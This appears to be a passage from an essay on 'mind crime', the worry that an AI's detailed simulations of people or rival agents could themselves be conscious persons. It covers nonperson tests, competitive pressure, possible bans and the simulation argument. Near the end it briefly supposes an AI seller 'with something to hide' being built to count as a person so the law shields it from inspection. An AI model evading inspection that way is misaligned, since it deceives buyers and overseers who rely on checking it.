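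According to Arbital, a test that reliably identifies simulations containing no persons is hard to find because even a sufficiently elaborate model of gravity could contain one, since stars could in principle form a computer that runs a person. The test therefore can't safely approve all models of gravity, or any other class of programs that can carry out every computation. One commenter adds that the test itself has to be safe. If it runs the model and asks whether it is conscious, any harm is already done by the time the test outputs "don't know". A test sophisticated enough to avoid this might create persons of its own while analysing the model.

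The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term mind crime for harm of this kind, which an AI does through its internal computations rather than its actions in the world. Arbital's list of sources includes models of humans, alien civilisations and the AI's own possible successors. An AI could also commit mind crime without modelling anyone, if the most efficient way to manage some part of itself, such as its memory, were to run a small conscious agent. In 2012, Alex Altair described a broader category called computation hazards, which are large harms that come merely from doing a great deal of computing. Altair was most concerned about computations that run nearly every possible algorithm, as an approximation of AIXI might, and computations that are especially likely to run a harmful algorithm, such as predictions of people.

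Efficiency may prevent some of this. Arbital notes that a good model of a human would often track probabilities, such as a 30% chance that she is angry, and never represent one exact person. Yudkowsky had already asked how anybody could know that such a model isn't conscious. The part of the model that represents an uncertain mood still interacts with all the other parts. A bank's credit score is presumably not a person, while a complete brain emulation has about as strong a claim to being one as any program could. Nobody knows where the line between them falls, or whether there is a sharp line.

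### Whether a copy would feel anything

One of the first commenters on *Dreams of AIXI* rejected the idea, arguing that simulating a thing doesn't create it. On this view, consciousness depends on the right physical process, which abstract computation doesn't supply. Another commenter argued similarly that solving Maxwell's equations, which describe light, doesn't produce any photons.

Cannell replied that a mind is more like *Hamlet* than like a photon. The play is a pattern of words, so any copy with those words is *Hamlet*, whatever it is printed on. A third participant argued that a sufficiently detailed model of a man would claim to be conscious for the same reasons that he does. That seems right about what the model would say, but it doesn't establish whether the model would feel anything, which was the question in the thread and is still unsettled.

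The objection that a simulation differs from the real thing has less force for the agents most likely to be copied, because they are already programs. A simulated storm is made of numbers and a real one is made of air, but running an AI seller's code on another computer runs the same program again. Someone who thinks the original is conscious therefore has little reason to deny that the copy is, though someone who thinks no program can be conscious can deny it of both.

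If AI agents are persons, then using them for ordinary work also creates and ends persons, far more of them than prediction does. A predictive copy might still have more grounds for complaint than a spur (a copy made to do a short task), because the simulator may deceive it, tempt it, threaten it or alter its mind, and the original may never have agreed to this.

### Would competition remove the scruples?

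Cannell didn't expect moral rules to stop anyone from simulating intelligent beings. He equated intelligence with simulation, so he thought an agent that refused to run such simulations would cripple itself, and that evolution would "strive to eliminate such ethics eventually". Another participant answered that evolution requires variation and competition, whereas a single AI that had gone through an intelligence explosion would have no competitors and would change its values only when its existing values gave it reason to. Cannell thought a single dominant AI was unlikely, and replied that competition always arrives eventually, even if it comes from other galaxies.

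Shulman's analysis supports Cannell for at least one kind of world. If anyone can copy workers freely, wages fall until they barely pay for the computers the workers run on. A lineage that is slightly less productive than its competitors then can't afford to exist. Shulman considers an economy that doubles every few weeks, in which a country that banned the most profitable practices could be overtaken within months. He adds that global governance could prevent this, and that emulations would have good reason to establish it.

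How fast the scruples would disappear depends on how much of a handicap they are, and Cannell simply assumed that the handicap was large. Suppose two powers live off what they own instead of wages, and refusing to simulate persons slows one of them by 1%. After the other has doubled in size 100 times, the scrupulous one has doubled 99 times and is half as large. But both would almost certainly have reached some physical limit long before then, since 100 doublings is growth of about 10^30-fold. A 1% handicap therefore wouldn't eliminate anyone, although a 30% handicap would leave the scrupulous power far behind. If analysis and behavioural models are nearly as good as copies, the handicap is small, so rhollerith's position on prediction, if correct, also counters Cannell's position on ethics.

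### What a ban would change

A commenter on *Nonperson Predicates* suggested that a ban should apply to methods, not hypotheses. The AI could still consider that somebody might be angry and reason abstractly about what an angry person would do, as long as it didn't simulate that person. Agents subject to this rule would use more direct analysis and behavioural models. They would also rely more on promises they can prove they will keep, such as spending limits, because checking the proof doesn't require simulating a mind.

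A milder rule would allow such copies but make them more expensive. Arbital mentions storing them instead of deleting them, and making sure that they don't suffer. Suppose a simulator had to pay $1,000 towards the future of each copy, on top of the $1 cost of running the episode. Running copies would then be cheaper than a $500,000 analysis only for questions that needed fewer than 500 episodes, down from 500,000 without the payment. Single decisions would still be worth simulating, but simulators would use other methods to search for a one-in-a-million breach.

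Much of the ban's effect would depend on how it defined a person. An agent looking for the most accurate model it may legally run will tend to find one that falls just short of that definition. Arbital warns that the best remaining option after such a ban is unusually likely to be conscious. Deducing what an agent will do, instead of running a copy of it, may not avoid the problem. The estimators that the Alignment Research Center hopes for could take as long as thousands of runs of the network they describe, and nobody knows whether a computation of that size about a mind could itself be a mind.

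The ban would also change which agents people build. Buyers could freely test a seller that was certainly not a person, so honest sellers would have a reason to be simple enough to rule out personhood. A seller with something to hide might instead be built to count as a person, because the law would protect it from inspection. Buyers might then distrust persons, much as they distrust sellers that keep their code private.

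A rule about running copies would be hard to enforce, because running one on your own computer has no visible effect outside it. Many rivals would need something like Shulman's monitoring teams inside one another's machines, while a single dominant agent would only have to follow its own rule. That may be the greatest moral difference between a world of many rivals and a world with one dominant agent.

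### Are we in one?

Cannell concluded from his argument that we are probably simulated ourselves. Bostrom had made the best-known case for taking this possibility seriously in 2003. He considered ancestor simulations, in which an advanced civilisation reruns its own history with conscious people in it. If there are *x* simulated people with experiences like ours for every real one, and we have no other evidence about which we are, the chance that we are simulated is

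*x*/(1 + *x*).

For *x* = 1,000, that is 99.9%. Bostrom concluded that either almost no civilisations reach the necessary power, or almost none of those that do run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly in one. He didn't claim that *x* is large.

Predictive copies of advanced agents hardly affect *x*. A copy of a seller considering a rival's offer doesn't remember being a human before the intelligence explosion, and a stored judge considering a case from the year 5000 remembers it only as something long past, if at all. Even 10^20 such episodes would not make it more likely that someone who seems to be living in 2026 is in one of them. The only predictive simulations that matter for *x* are those of times like ours, such as Cannell's histories and Tallinn's trees.

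Even those may contain fewer people than an ancestor simulation would. A simulator that wants to know how a superintelligence arose can represent most of humanity with rough statistical models and simulate in detail only the people whose decisions matter. If it simulates 10,000 of eight billion people in full, it needs 800,000 runs to produce as many simulated people as there are real ones. It might also simulate only part of a life. To find out how an engineer would react to an alarm, it could create the engineer with a complete set of childhood memories and run a single afternoon. The engineer couldn't tell from those memories that they had existed only for that afternoon. About 140,000 five-hour afternoons add up to one 80-year life, so short runs add little to *x* unless there are a great many.

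Tallinn's tree explains less than it seems to about why we find ourselves shortly before a possible intelligence explosion, even though most of its branches are there. If the branches keep multiplying until the explosion, most simulated people should find themselves seconds away from it, not years. We also already know roughly what stage we have reached, and a tree with eight branches at that stage contains as many people in our position as eight separate histories do. Our position is therefore equally good evidence for both. Any reason to prefer the tree has to come from elsewhere, such as the computing it saves.

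All of this assumes that simulated people are conscious. If they aren't, *x* is zero and prediction involves no mind crime. If they are, the moral argument against simulating them is also evidence about whether we are in a simulation. One of Cannell's critics pointed out that if it is wrong to simulate a world like ours, and a civilisation like ours would come to see this and refrain, then no future civilisation with a past like ours is likely to be simulating us. That doesn't cover aliens with different morals, and Cannell considered aliens the likelier simulators because the galaxy is so much older than the Sun.
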